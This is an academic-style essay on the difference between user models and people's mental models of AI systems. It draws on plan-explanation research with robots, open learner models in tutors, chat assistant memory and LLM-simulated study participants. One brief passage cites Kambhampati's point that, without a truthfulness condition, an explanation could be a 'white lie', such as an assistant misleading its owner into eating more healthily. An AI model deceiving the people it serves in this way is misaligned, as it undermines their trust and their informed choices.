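The user models in tutors, expert systems and chat assistants mostly describe a person's skills, tastes or circumstances. But a system can also estimate what the person believes about the system, in which case its user model describes the person's mental model. A person's mental model can also include beliefs about a user model, such as what a recommender has inferred about them. If the distinction between mental models and user models fails anywhere, it is probably in these nested cases.

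### A robot that tucks in its arm

Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University works on planning, in which a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, gives each model in an interaction its own symbol:

| Symbol | Who holds the model | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
| Mᴿ | The robot | The robot's own abilities and goals |
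| Mᴿₕ | The person | The robot's abilities and goals |
| M̃ᴿₕ | The robot | The person's model of the robot |
| M̃ᴴᵣ | The robot | The person's abilities and goals |

Mᴿₕ is a mental model and M̃ᴴᵣ is an ordinary user model. M̃ᴿₕ is the nested model, the robot's estimate of Mᴿₕ. A robot can use M̃ᴴᵣ to help people or keep out of their way. It can use M̃ᴿₕ to act as people expect, or to explain itself when it can't.

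A robot can't learn M̃ᴿₕ, its estimate of the model people have of it, just by watching them work. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that records of what people do show how they do a task themselves, but people may expect a robot to do it differently.

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, treated explanation as a way of closing the gap between Mᴿ and Mᴿₕ. The robot has a plan that is the cheapest one available according to its own model, but the person can think of a cheaper one. A complete explanation is a set of changes, ℰ, to the person's model that removes the disagreement:

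cost of the robot's plan in (Mᴿₕ + ℰ) = lowest cost of any plan in (Mᴿₕ + ℰ)

Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot that can topple if it drives with its arm out and its torso raised. It has to carry a block to another location, and its plan has four steps: pick up the block, tuck in the arm, move, and put the block down. The operator sees no need for the second step, so she expects a plan with three. She is missing three facts:

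- A: Fetch must tuck in its arm before moving.
- B: Fetch must lower its torso before moving.
- C: Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso.

If every step costs the same, it is possible to work out how the plan looks to her after each possible explanation.

| Facts she learns | Shortest plan she can think of | How the robot's plan looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 steps | Too long |
| A | 4 steps | As good as any |
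| B | 4 steps | Impossible, because the torso is still up |
| C | 3 steps | Too long |
| A and B | 5 steps | Impossible, because the torso is still up |
| A and C | 4 steps | As good as any |
| B and C | 4 steps | As good as any |
| A, B and C | 4 steps | As good as any |

The smallest explanation that works is A. A program can find it by starting from the operator's model, trying one change at a time, and solving the planning problem again after each change.

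Fact A stops working as an explanation if the operator later learns B, because she still doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also define a longer kind of explanation that stays valid whatever else the person learns about the robot. For Fetch, Sreedharan and colleagues give B and C, although according to the table, A and C would also work.

An explanation can succeed by this standard and still leave the mental model wrong. Suppose the operator has learned only A, and the next day Fetch starts with its arm tucked in but its torso raised. It lowers its torso before moving, and she is puzzled again.

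The equation doesn't require ℰ to be true either. Chakraborti and colleagues add that condition separately, by allowing only changes that agree with the robot's own model. Kambhampati notes that without this condition, a system could tell white lies, as when a personal assistant misleads its owner into eating more healthily.

### When the estimate is uncertain

The 2017 method starts from the person's model. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that the robot had a complete and correct copy of that model, and that the person could plan as well as the robot. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first assumption unrealistic for robots that assist people. Users would find it a chore to supply their whole mental model, and they may not realise that the robot has no record of some object they mention. The paper's system uses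 a language model to compare the user's question with the robot's data and predict where the user's model differs from the robot's.

Sreedharan and colleagues let the robot keep several possible versions of the person's model. In one example, a robot searches a damaged building on behalf of a commander who is elsewhere. It is unsure whether she holds each of four beliefs, so there are 16 possible mental models. The robot can look for an explanation that works for all 16, but this may include things she already knows, which Sreedharan and colleagues think could annoy her and reduce her trust. Or it can ask whether she knows that a certain path has collapsed. If she does, it may not have to explain anything. Moore and Paris's LISP adviser also relied on its users to make up for a poor user model, but it waited for them to type "Huh?".

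### Tests with maps

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) is a follow-up to the 2017 paper with nearly the same title. It tested these explanations on people in a simulated search of a damaged building, where the robot had an up-to-date map and the commander had an outdated one.

In the first study, 22 people played the robot. They saw both maps and marked corrections on the commander's map to justify 12 routes. Twelve participants only had to show that each route would work and was the best available, and they usually marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they usually produced the smallest complete explanation, as the algorithm would. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added notes comparing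 the route's cost with that of the alternatives.

In the second study, 27 people played the commander and judged whether the robot's routes were the best available or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, and lost 20 for a wrong one and 5 for each explanation they requested. People who asked for an explanation usually judged the route correctly, but the reported results cover only those people, so they don't show how many would have been right without one.

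The robot could also avoid explaining by taking the route that looked best on the commander's map. Those routes had an average cost of 16, compared with 5.5 for the robot's preferred routes, which took an average of 2.5 corrections to explain. Yet people asked for an explanation about a third of the time even when the route was the best one on their map. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this to the scoring, which encouraged caution, and to the effort of checking a route. The result suggests that a plan can agree with someone's mental model and still need explaining, because the person hasn't worked out everything that follows from the model.

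The experimenters had drawn the commander's map themselves, so the robot's copy of it was correct from the start. The studies therefore tested whether the corrections helped, not whether a robot can estimate a mental model. How to choose the corrections is also in doubt. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people valued some explanations more than others that were equivalent in theory. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) accepts the evidence that this kind of explanation suits simple planning problems, but questions whether a plan must be the best available before a system can explain it.

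### The bars on the screen

The reverse case is a person's mental model of the system's user model. Suppose the algebra tutor has never shown the student its estimate. She can be wrong about both her own skill and what the tutor has recorded. She might think she is good at equations and assume that the tutor's estimate is high, when it is 37 per cent.

An open learner model is a student model that the student can see, often as a row of bars. A glance at the bars can correct her belief about the system's estimate of her skill, but it may not help her judge that skill more accurately or understand what makes the bars change.

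In *Students' Understanding of Their Student Model* (2011), Long and Aleven studied 47 high school students near Pittsburgh who had used a mathematics tutor for at least three years. The tutor displayed its knowledge-tracing estimates as bars, which turned gold when a student mastered a skill. For 35 of the students, Long and Aleven picked one skill that the tutor rated above 0.6 and another that it rated below 0.4, and asked the students to rate themselves on both from 1 to 7. The average self-rating was 4.97 for the high skill and 5.16 for the low one, a difference that was not statistically significant.

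After three years, the students' views of their own skills didn't follow the tutor's estimates, although most said they looked at the bars after every problem. Long and Aleven think the students probably judged themselves badly, but this conclusion depends on the researchers' assumption that the tutor was accurate. The students may also not have understood the skill names. Only about a quarter gave an example of a problem that used the skill in question, and their teacher also found some of the names confusing.

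Long and Aleven interviewed five of the students, and three also wrongly thought that a bar would keep falling as they asked for more detailed hints. A student who believes this might avoid a hint that she needs. Her mental model of the tutor would be wrong about how the student model changes, even if every number in the student model were accurate.

### Does seeing the estimate help?

A later version of the tutor asked students to rate their own skills before it showed them the bars. According to *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018), this significantly improved their learning, but the evidence is more mixed. In the smaller of two classroom experiments, students benefited from the open learner model. In the larger one, they benefited only when they also helped choose which problems they did.

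Weaker students may gain the most from seeing their student models. *Evaluating the Effect of Open Student Models on Self-Assessment* describes two tutors that show these models as simple bars, and reports that less able students who could see their models did significantly better than similar students who couldn't. In *Impact of Open Social Student Modeling on Self-Assessment of Performance*, Somyürek and Brusilovsky (2015) found that open student models improved students' regular assessments of their own performance in an 11-week database course.

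*Open learner models and pedagogical strategies in higher education* (Robles Mucho, Andrade-Girón and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies and sorts open learner models into four groups by how much control students have. Students can only view models in the first group, but they can dispute those in the second and directly edit those in the third. Models in the fourth group adapt their guidance to each student. In one of the studies, on a programming course in Taiwan, 75 per cent of students overestimated their mastery, and 66 per cent changed their self-assessment after the model's feedback.

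Changing a self-assessment to match the tutor's improves it only if the tutor is right. If the algebra student copies answers, the tutor overestimates her skill, and she can read its estimate correctly from her bar but come away with a false belief about her algebra. Letting her edit the estimate might help, although *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019) mentions anecdotal evidence that students trusted a tutor more when they could not change its assessment.

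### What people think an assistant has inferred

Many recommenders show nothing like a skill bar, so people have to guess from the recommendations how the system represents them. Someone who gets three horror films in a row may decide that the service has classified them as a horror fan. They could be right, or the service might be promoting the same films to everyone.

Sreedharan and colleagues worry more about people who don't suspect that a simple tool is modelling them. They think people would be much more guarded on social media if they realised the platforms were profiling them, though they offer this as an opinion, not a finding. The 2024 chatbot dashboard gives some support to this view, since it made some users trust the chatbot less.

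People who know about a chat assistant's memory can still be wrong about how it works. They might assume that ChatGPT saves only what they ask it to, although users requested few of its saved memories. Or they might delete the memory "is a vegetarian" and expect the assistant to stop suggesting lentils. It may keep doing so for the rest of the conversation, because earlier messages still mention the diet.

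To check beliefs like these, a researcher needs to elicit the person's account and get a reading of the system's user model. The reading is easy to get from saved memories, but for an implicit user model it may come from a probe that makes errors. In the wedding example, the woman who gets advice about men's suits may rightly conclude that the chatbot has taken her for a man. If a probe mistakenly gave the reading "female", a researcher who trusted it would mark her belief as false.

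### Studying both sides at once

Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants. Mutual theory of mind is a proposal to extend this idea to both sides of an interaction between a person and an AI system. It involves studying their models of each other together, including how each changes in response to the other.

*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for correcting only one side, since neither the robot nor the person is likely to start with a complete picture of the task. In its proposed system, either can raise a possible mismatch in ordinary language, and a language model processes the conversation so that both can update their understanding.

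An experiment proposed in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) would score the accuracy of a person's and a robot's models separately from how well the models agree. Suppose three facts matter for a kitchen job. The robot's model starts with the first and second, and the person's with the second and third. Each model is missing one fact, and the two models differ by two facts. If the person tells the robot the third fact, the robot's model becomes complete, the person's is still missing the first fact, and the models differ by only one.

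Keeping these scores separate makes sense because two models can agree and both be wrong. The robot's model and the person's model may both show the mug in the cupboard after somebody has moved it to the sink. The planned experiment couldn't produce this case, since it would give the robot and the person only true facts.

The robot's and the person's models are also both models of the kitchen, so neither is about the other. The robot and the person could come to agree on where everything is even if the person still wrongly believed the robot couldn't see the sink. A study of mutual theory of mind would have to measure that belief too.

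### Does the distinction survive?

Someone could argue that nesting makes the distinction pointless. M̃ᴿₕ is a user model that consists only of claims about a mental model, and the student's belief about her skill bar is a mental model of a user model. If each can contain the other, it may seem better to describe one shared system.

The notation is inconsistent across these sources. Mᴴ stands for the person's model of the robot in the 2017 paper, but for the person's own abilities and goals in Kambhampati's address. In the 2018 study, M with a superscript H and a subscript R stands for the person's model of the robot. Kambhampati uses a symbol with a superscript H and a lowercase subscript r for the robot's model of the person.

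But the models themselves are easy to separate, because each has one holder and one object. Take the operator's belief about whether Fetch must tuck in its arm, and the robot's estimate of that belief:

| The operator's belief | The robot's estimate of her belief | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| It must (true) | She knows | The robot rightly says nothing |
| It must (true) | She doesn't know | The robot tells her something she knows |
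| It needn't (false) | She doesn't know | The robot gives her the fact she needs |
| It needn't (false) | She knows | The robot says nothing, and she is puzzled |

Only the nested model is wrong in the second row, and only the mental model it describes is wrong in the third. An engineer who sees only that the operator is puzzled can't tell whether the robot has misjudged what she believes or has no way to explain itself. To find out, the engineer would have to ask the operator what she believes and compare her answer with the robot's estimate.

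A harder objection is that the two models can change each other. Suppose the algebra student sees her bar at 37 per cent, decides that the tutor has given up on her, and stops trying. Her next answers are wrong, the bar falls, and she takes this as proof that she was right. A researcher would have to study her beliefs and the tutor's estimate together to explain her results.

The student's model of the tutor and the tutor's model of the student should still be treated as separate, because a teacher would have to decide which to change. With the settings used earlier, one correct answer would move the bar from 37 to about 75 per cent. Telling the student this might persuade her that the tutor hasn't given up on her, but the bar won't move until she solves a problem.

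## Why research on explanation should keep the two apart

Suppose the developers of the algebra tutor add a message to the screen, such as "You solved the last two, so here is a harder one." They want to know whether it works. They have already checked the tutor's estimates of skill against a written test and found them accurate, but that doesn't answer the question. The argument goes like this:

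1. An explanation of an AI system succeeds if the person who receives it understands the system better.
2. Understanding the system better means having a better mental model of it.
3. A user model belongs to the system. Most user models describe something else about the person, such as skill or taste, and one that does describe the person's mental model is at best an estimate of it.
4. An estimate can be accurate whether or not the thing it estimates has improved.
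5. The accuracy of a user model therefore can't show that an explanation worked.

A nested model, in which the tutor stores what the student believes about it, doesn't solve this problem. If the entry changes from "selection is random" to "selection depends on my answers", that doesn't show that the message worked, because the tutor might have changed the entry simply because it displayed the message. To check the new entry, the developers would have to ask the student to predict what the tutor will do next, and once they had her predictions they wouldn't need the entry.

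People also want explanations for reasons other than understanding. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) propose judging an explanation by its purpose. When an explanation advises people who were refused a loan, each applicant's score is how much good the advice does, or zero if the applicant doesn't follow it, and the explanation's score is the average. An explanation could score well without teaching anyone how the bank's program works. But a researcher would still have to find out what the applicants did, which accurate records of their incomes and debts wouldn't show.

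### From explanation to performance

Hoffman and colleagues' hypothesis about good explanations can be written as a chain:

good, satisfying explanation → good mental model → appropriate trust and better performance

Trust is appropriate if people rely on the system where it does well and not where it does badly.

Hoffman and colleagues treat every link as a hypothesis and list predictions to test. One is that satisfying explanations improve performance. Another is that performance depends on how correct and complete a person's mental model is. A third is that people will rely on a system appropriately if they have had a chance to explore what it can and can't do.

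The chain doesn't include a user model. Yet at the end of the paper, Hoffman and colleagues describe it as covering "explanations, user models, and performance". They evidently mean mental models, an easy slip to make even though they had just explained the difference.

A satisfying explanation doesn't always produce a good mental model. Hoffman and colleagues define satisfaction as the degree to which users feel that they understand a system. To test a questionnaire that measures it, they asked eight volunteers to rate good explanations and deliberately bad ones, which left out a lot and included some false statements. The good explanations scored about 43 on average and the bad ones about 30, but with so few people the difference wasn't statistically significant. They also note that an explanation can overwhelm people or discourage questions, and so reinforce a flawed mental model.

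Some evidence supports the chain. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, equipped a real self-driving car to explain its planning in terms of concepts that people understand. With these explanations, the driver predicted the car's behaviour better and adjusted their own behaviour accordingly. The evidence came from the driver's predictions, so it doesn't depend on whether the car held any information about the driver.

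### Four students

In the algebra example, a student has an accurate mental model if she knows that the tutor uses her answers to choose her problems. The student model is accurate if its estimate matches what she can do without help. All four combinations can occur:

| | Student model accurate | Student model inaccurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Mental model accurate** | She knows that her answers affect the choice of problems, and she does her own work | She knows that right answers bring harder problems, and she copies some to get ahead |
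| **Mental model inaccurate** | She thinks the problems are random, but she does her own work | She thinks the problems are random, and she copies answers because she believes they have no effect |

Real students do something like the copying in the top row. *Do intelligent tutoring systems benefit K-12 students?* (2025), an analysis of studies in American schools, describes students who "game the system" by rapidly requesting hints or answers without engaging with the material. These students have evidently learned something about how the tutor responds. If the tutor gives full credit for an answer taken from a hint, it will overestimate their skill.

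A successful explanation can even make the student model less accurate. Suppose a student who does her own work reads the new message and realises that right answers bring harder problems. She prefers easy ones, so she gets the next problem wrong on purpose. With the settings used earlier, that would lower an estimate of 0.775 to 0.37. The explanation has improved her mental model, and as a result the tutor's estimate is now much too low.

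### Mistakes that follow from merging them

If developers treat the user model as a record of what people understand, they end up using the system's own assumptions to judge its explanations. Moore and Paris's LISP adviser treated a term as known once it had explained the term and the user hadn't objected. That is a reasonable basis for choosing what to say next, but it doesn't reliably show whether the explanation worked. If 100 students see the algebra tutor's message and ten ask what it means, this method would count 90 successes, including any students who never read the message. The tutor could run a fair test by asking students to predict its next choice and scoring their answers against the rule it actually uses.

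Another mistake is to count satisfaction with personalised wording as understanding. *Toward Personalized XAI* describes an experiment by Tintarev and Masthoff on explanations that mentioned only the features that most interested each user. People were more satisfied with these explanations but no more satisfied with the recommended items. *Investigating the Effectiveness of Explanations in Active Video Watching* (2025) reports that students on a video-learning platform found its explanations clear and correct, and that students who received them wrote more high-quality comments. These are good results for a course, but a student can find an explanation clear and still misunderstand the platform.

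With language models, a researcher might also mistake a probe's reading for the user's own view. Holmov and colleagues used probes to estimate several user attributes from activations, including trust in AI. Suppose a chat assistant explains how its memory works, and the reading for trust then goes from low to high. The explanation is now part of the conversation, so it can change the activations even if the user hasn't read it. And a user who does trust the assistant more may still not know what it saves.

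### A tutor that explained its hints

A system needs information about a person to tailor an explanation to them, so research on explanation can't ignore user models. Cristina Conati of the University of British Columbia and her colleagues have studied tailored explanations with a tutor called the ACSP applet. It teaches an algorithm for constraint satisfaction problems, which require giving every variable a value without breaking any rules, as when a school fits its classes into a timetable.

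The applet's user model came from the records of 110 earlier students. A program grouped the students by how they used the applet and how much they learned, then extracted rules that distinguished the groups. For example, frequent use of the Reset button was a sign of lower learning, and pausing after clicking on part of a problem was a sign of higher learning. Each rule has a weight, and to score a student for a group, the applet adds up the weights of the group's rules that match the student's behaviour and divides by the total weight of all the group's rules. In one example, a student scores 432 ÷ 1,383, or about 0.31, for lower learning and 0 for higher learning, so the applet suggests using Reset less.

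In an earlier evaluation, this user model put students in the right group 84 per cent of the time. Conati's group then added pages that students could open from a hint. The pages explained why the student had received the hint, why the applet had predicted lower learning, and how it had calculated the scores. These explanations were largely about the user model, so whether they are true depends partly on its accuracy. A student put in the wrong group could get a clear explanation of a mistaken judgement. But the 84 per cent figure doesn't measure whether students understood the pages.

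The first version of *Toward Personalized XAI*, from December 2019, had no comparison group. Of its 43 participants, 26 received hints, and 20 of those opened an explanation. These 20 spent an average of 66 seconds on the explanation pages and generally liked them. Of the six who didn't open one, three said they weren't interested in the hints, and three thought the hints needed no explanation.

A later version of the study recruited 72 people and compared 24 who had explanations with 17 who didn't. Those with explanations trusted the hints more, found them more helpful and were keener to have them again. However, the groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about the algorithm or in how well they thought they understood the hints. In Hoffman and colleagues' chain, a better mental model should lead to appropriate trust. Here trust was higher without clear evidence of a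 better mental model, although a comparison of 41 people could easily have missed a modest improvement.

The study did find reasons to tailor explanations. Less conscientious students learned more when the hints came with explanations, while highly conscientious students learned less. Good readers found the hints less confusing with explanations, but weaker readers tended to find them more confusing, probably because the pages contained so much text.

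Bahel, Sriram and Conati (2024), in *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, followed this up by recruiting 39 students who scored low on both conscientiousness and need for cognition (a liking for mental effort). In the personalised version, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint, and a message encouraged students to stay if they tried to close it within 27 seconds. The control group had to open the same pages themselves.

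| | Personalised | Original |
|---|---|---|
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 34 seconds | 7 seconds |
| Average share of the possible improvement achieved on the test | 70% | 20% |

Students with the personalised version also rated their general understanding of the hints higher. They tended to rate the explanations as more distracting and confusing, but those differences were not statistically significant. If Bahel and colleagues had measured only satisfaction, the original version might have looked better.

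The difference in learning is surprisingly large for a page that opens by itself, so the study needs repeating with more students. It also doesn't show that a user model helped, because Bahel and colleagues chose the participants with standard personality tests and gave every student in the personalised group the same treatment, so the applet never had to work out who needed it. In *Classifying long-term traits from action and eye-tracking data for personalized XAI*, Graham investigates whether a tutor could predict such traits from what students do and where they look. Even if it could, researchers would still need to test whether its choices of explanation helped.

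### Explaining with a forgetting rate

A system could use a user model as the content of an explanation, rather than to choose one. In *Three levels at which the user's cognition can be represented*, Liefooghe and van Maanen (2023) argue that user models based on theories of human thinking could make AI systems easier to explain. They compare programs that teach facts, such as the capitals of Europe, with electronic flashcards.

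The simplest programs repeat the cards that a learner gets wrong. Liefooghe and van Maanen call this the anecdotal level, because it uses general knowledge about memory without representing the learner's own memory. At the computational level, a program estimates the learner's ability and each fact's difficulty to predict whether the learner will answer correctly. At the algorithmic level, it simulates the process of remembering. Their example is RuggedLearning, which uses ACT-R's theory of memory to estimate how quickly each learner forgets and repeats a fact just before the learner is likely to forget it.

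In a simplified version of that theory, the strength of a memory *t* minutes after someone studies a fact is:

strength = *t*^(−*d*)

Here *d* is the learner's forgetting rate. Suppose the program repeats a fact when its strength falls to 0.25. A learner with a rate of 0.5 needs to see it again after 16 minutes, and one with a rate of 0.25 can wait 256 minutes. Liefooghe and van Maanen write that the program gives more practice when the forgetting rate is low, but they must mean high.

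Because the rate has a meaning, a developer can turn it into a sentence, such as "You are seeing Vilnius again because you tend to forget capitals after about a quarter of an hour." A developer can't do the same with the unlabelled numbers inside a deep knowledge tracing network. Being able to explain the rate seems a real advantage, provided the user model is right. Liefooghe and van Maanen stress this condition themselves, using the example of AI systems that try to detect lies from brief facial expressions. If such expressions don't indicate lying, an explanation that cites them is wrong too. Similarly, a learner who answers slowly because her phone rang may get a false explanation about her memory.

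An accurate user model can therefore help make an explanation true. Liefooghe and van Maanen did not test whether it also makes the explanation easier to understand. The learner might still form a false mental model from a true explanation. She might read the sentence about Vilnius, decide that the program has judged her unintelligent, and assume that it will now give her only easy capitals.

### Language models in place of participants

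Some researchers also test explanations on simulated users. For example, *ConSim* (2025) has a language model predict another AI system's outputs with the help of an explanation. Researchers use the same kind of task to study people's mental models, but here the "user" is a design-time model of users. *ConSim* presents the results as an approximation that can help justify a later study with people. In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), researchers compared language models with 38 people as judges of explanations. Even perfect agreement would show only that the models judged the explanations as people did, without measuring what anyone learned from them.

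In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny and colleagues adapted five published studies of people and ran them with 14 language models. They checked whether the models put the explanations in the same order as people had. The average correlation across all models and tasks was 0.65, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

| Task | What the study compared | Average correlation |
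|---|---|---|
| Rating interest in a recommended film | 6 conditions | 0.76 |
| Learning to predict outcomes | 3 conditions | 0.71 |
| Deciding when to rely on an AI system | 3 conditions | 0.67 |
| Improving an AI system | 3 conditions | 0.57 |
| Rating willingness to follow loan advice | 200 plans | 0.51 |

For the loan advice, the figure shows how strongly the models preferred plans that required smaller changes, as people had in the original study.

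These results are encouraging but easy to overrate. With three conditions and no ties, the correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, and a random ordering would score at least 0.5 half the time. Still, eight of the 14 models ordered the conditions correctly in the learning task, far more than the two or so expected from guessing.

That task comes closest to testing a mental model. In the original study, people learned to predict the results of a formula for blood alcohol. Those shown what change would have altered each result got 63.6 per cent right, compared with 61.4 per cent for those shown causal explanations and 59.0 per cent for those given no explanation. The formula was probably in the language models' training data, so Kenny and colleagues gave the models invented data with unlabelled features instead.

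Kenny and colleagues explain how a simulation can get the order right even when its scores are wrong. If *e*₁ and *e*₂ are its errors for two explanations, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ are people's real average scores, the order is safe when:

|*e*₁ − *e*₂| < |*m*₁ − *m*₂|

In the blood alcohol study, the best explanation beat no explanation by 4.6 points. If simulated users scored 20 points too high in both conditions, the order would stay the same. But if they scored 18 points too high with the explanation and 24 too high without it, the simulated scores would be 81.6 and 83.0, and the explanation would seem to lower scores. Simulations are therefore least reliable when explanations differ only slightly in their effects, which is when researchers most need a careful comparison.

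Good results on one task didn't guarantee good results on another. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus matched people's order exactly in the learning and reliance tasks but scored −0.5 on improving an AI system. In another task, text classification, the models did so well without help that an explanation could hardly improve their performance. This problem may get worse as models become more capable. Kenny and colleagues conclude that simulations should complement tests with people, and acknowledge that matching results don't show that models and people reason in the same way.

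Other comparisons also suggest caution about simulated participants. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) tested algorithms that infer which writing style someone prefers, using 30 people and simulated participants based on GPT-4o. The algorithms were building user models, so the simulated version used one model of a person to test another. Gröner and Chiou found hints of bias and a lack of depth that kept GPT-4o from simulating people accurately. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews how researchers validate simulations. It includes a comparison with 3,200 people from 16 identity groups, in which the researchers warn that language models can misrepresent such groups and flatten the differences within them. In research on explanation, this flattening could hide a misunderstanding that only one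 reader in ten has.

### Measuring both models

The algebra tutor's developers could measure the two models separately when they test their message. They know the tutor's rule for choosing problems, so they can score students' beliefs against it. Schrills and Franke recommend comparing a person's mental model with the system before and after an explanation, and judging the explanation by the change.

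After students have used the tutor for a week, the developers would randomly assign them to four groups. One group would get no message, and another would get the standard message. In the tailored group, the tutor would use its student model to choose between a short message and a longer one with an example. In the mismatched group, it would make that choice using its estimates for another student. The tailored and mismatched groups would see a similar mix of messages, so comparing their results would show whether matching the message to the student helps.

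| What the developers measure | How they measure it | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Each student's mental model of the tutor | Ten predictions before the message and ten after, each with a reason and a confidence rating | The tutor's actual rule |
| The accuracy of the student model | The tutor's estimates of algebra skill | A supervised written test |
| Satisfaction and trust | Short ratings at several points | The students' predictions |

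The predictions should be about imaginary students, so that a student's opinion of her own algebra doesn't affect her answers. One question might be: "Ben has solved his last three problems, and Mia has got her last three wrong. Who will get the harder problem next?" The options should include "There is no way to tell", because a student who believes the problems are drawn at random ought to choose it.

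The developers should check the student model across many students. With the slip and guess rates used earlier, students with an estimate of 0.37 should get about 46 per cent of the test questions right on average (0.37 × 0.9 + 0.63 × 0.2), but each student should score near either 90 or 20 per cent.

The study needs a group without a message because the questions might prompt students to work out how the tutor behaves. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* warns that experiments often push participants to explain the system to themselves. It also recommends interviews after the prediction task, which could reveal different reasons behind the same answer. The tutor shouldn't have access to the predictions, or it might use them to change the messages during the study.

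If the tailored group predicts the tutor's choices better than the mismatched group, those predictions would show that the student model helped the tutor explain itself. If the tailored group only rates its messages more highly, the developers will have learned which wording students prefer.

The participants should also resemble the people who will use the tutor. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) tests whether language models' explanations of their own answers help people predict how those models will behave. Its 28 volunteers were all university students, and 18 described themselves as very familiar with language models. Teenagers learning algebra might read the same explanations differently.

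Simulated students could still be useful before the study begins. In *UnexpectedParrots* (2026), researchers read simulated participants' reasoning to see whether they interpret a question as intended, before people answer it. The algebra tutor's developers could do the same with the question about Ben and Mia, and rewrite it if some simulated students took "harder" to mean "longer".
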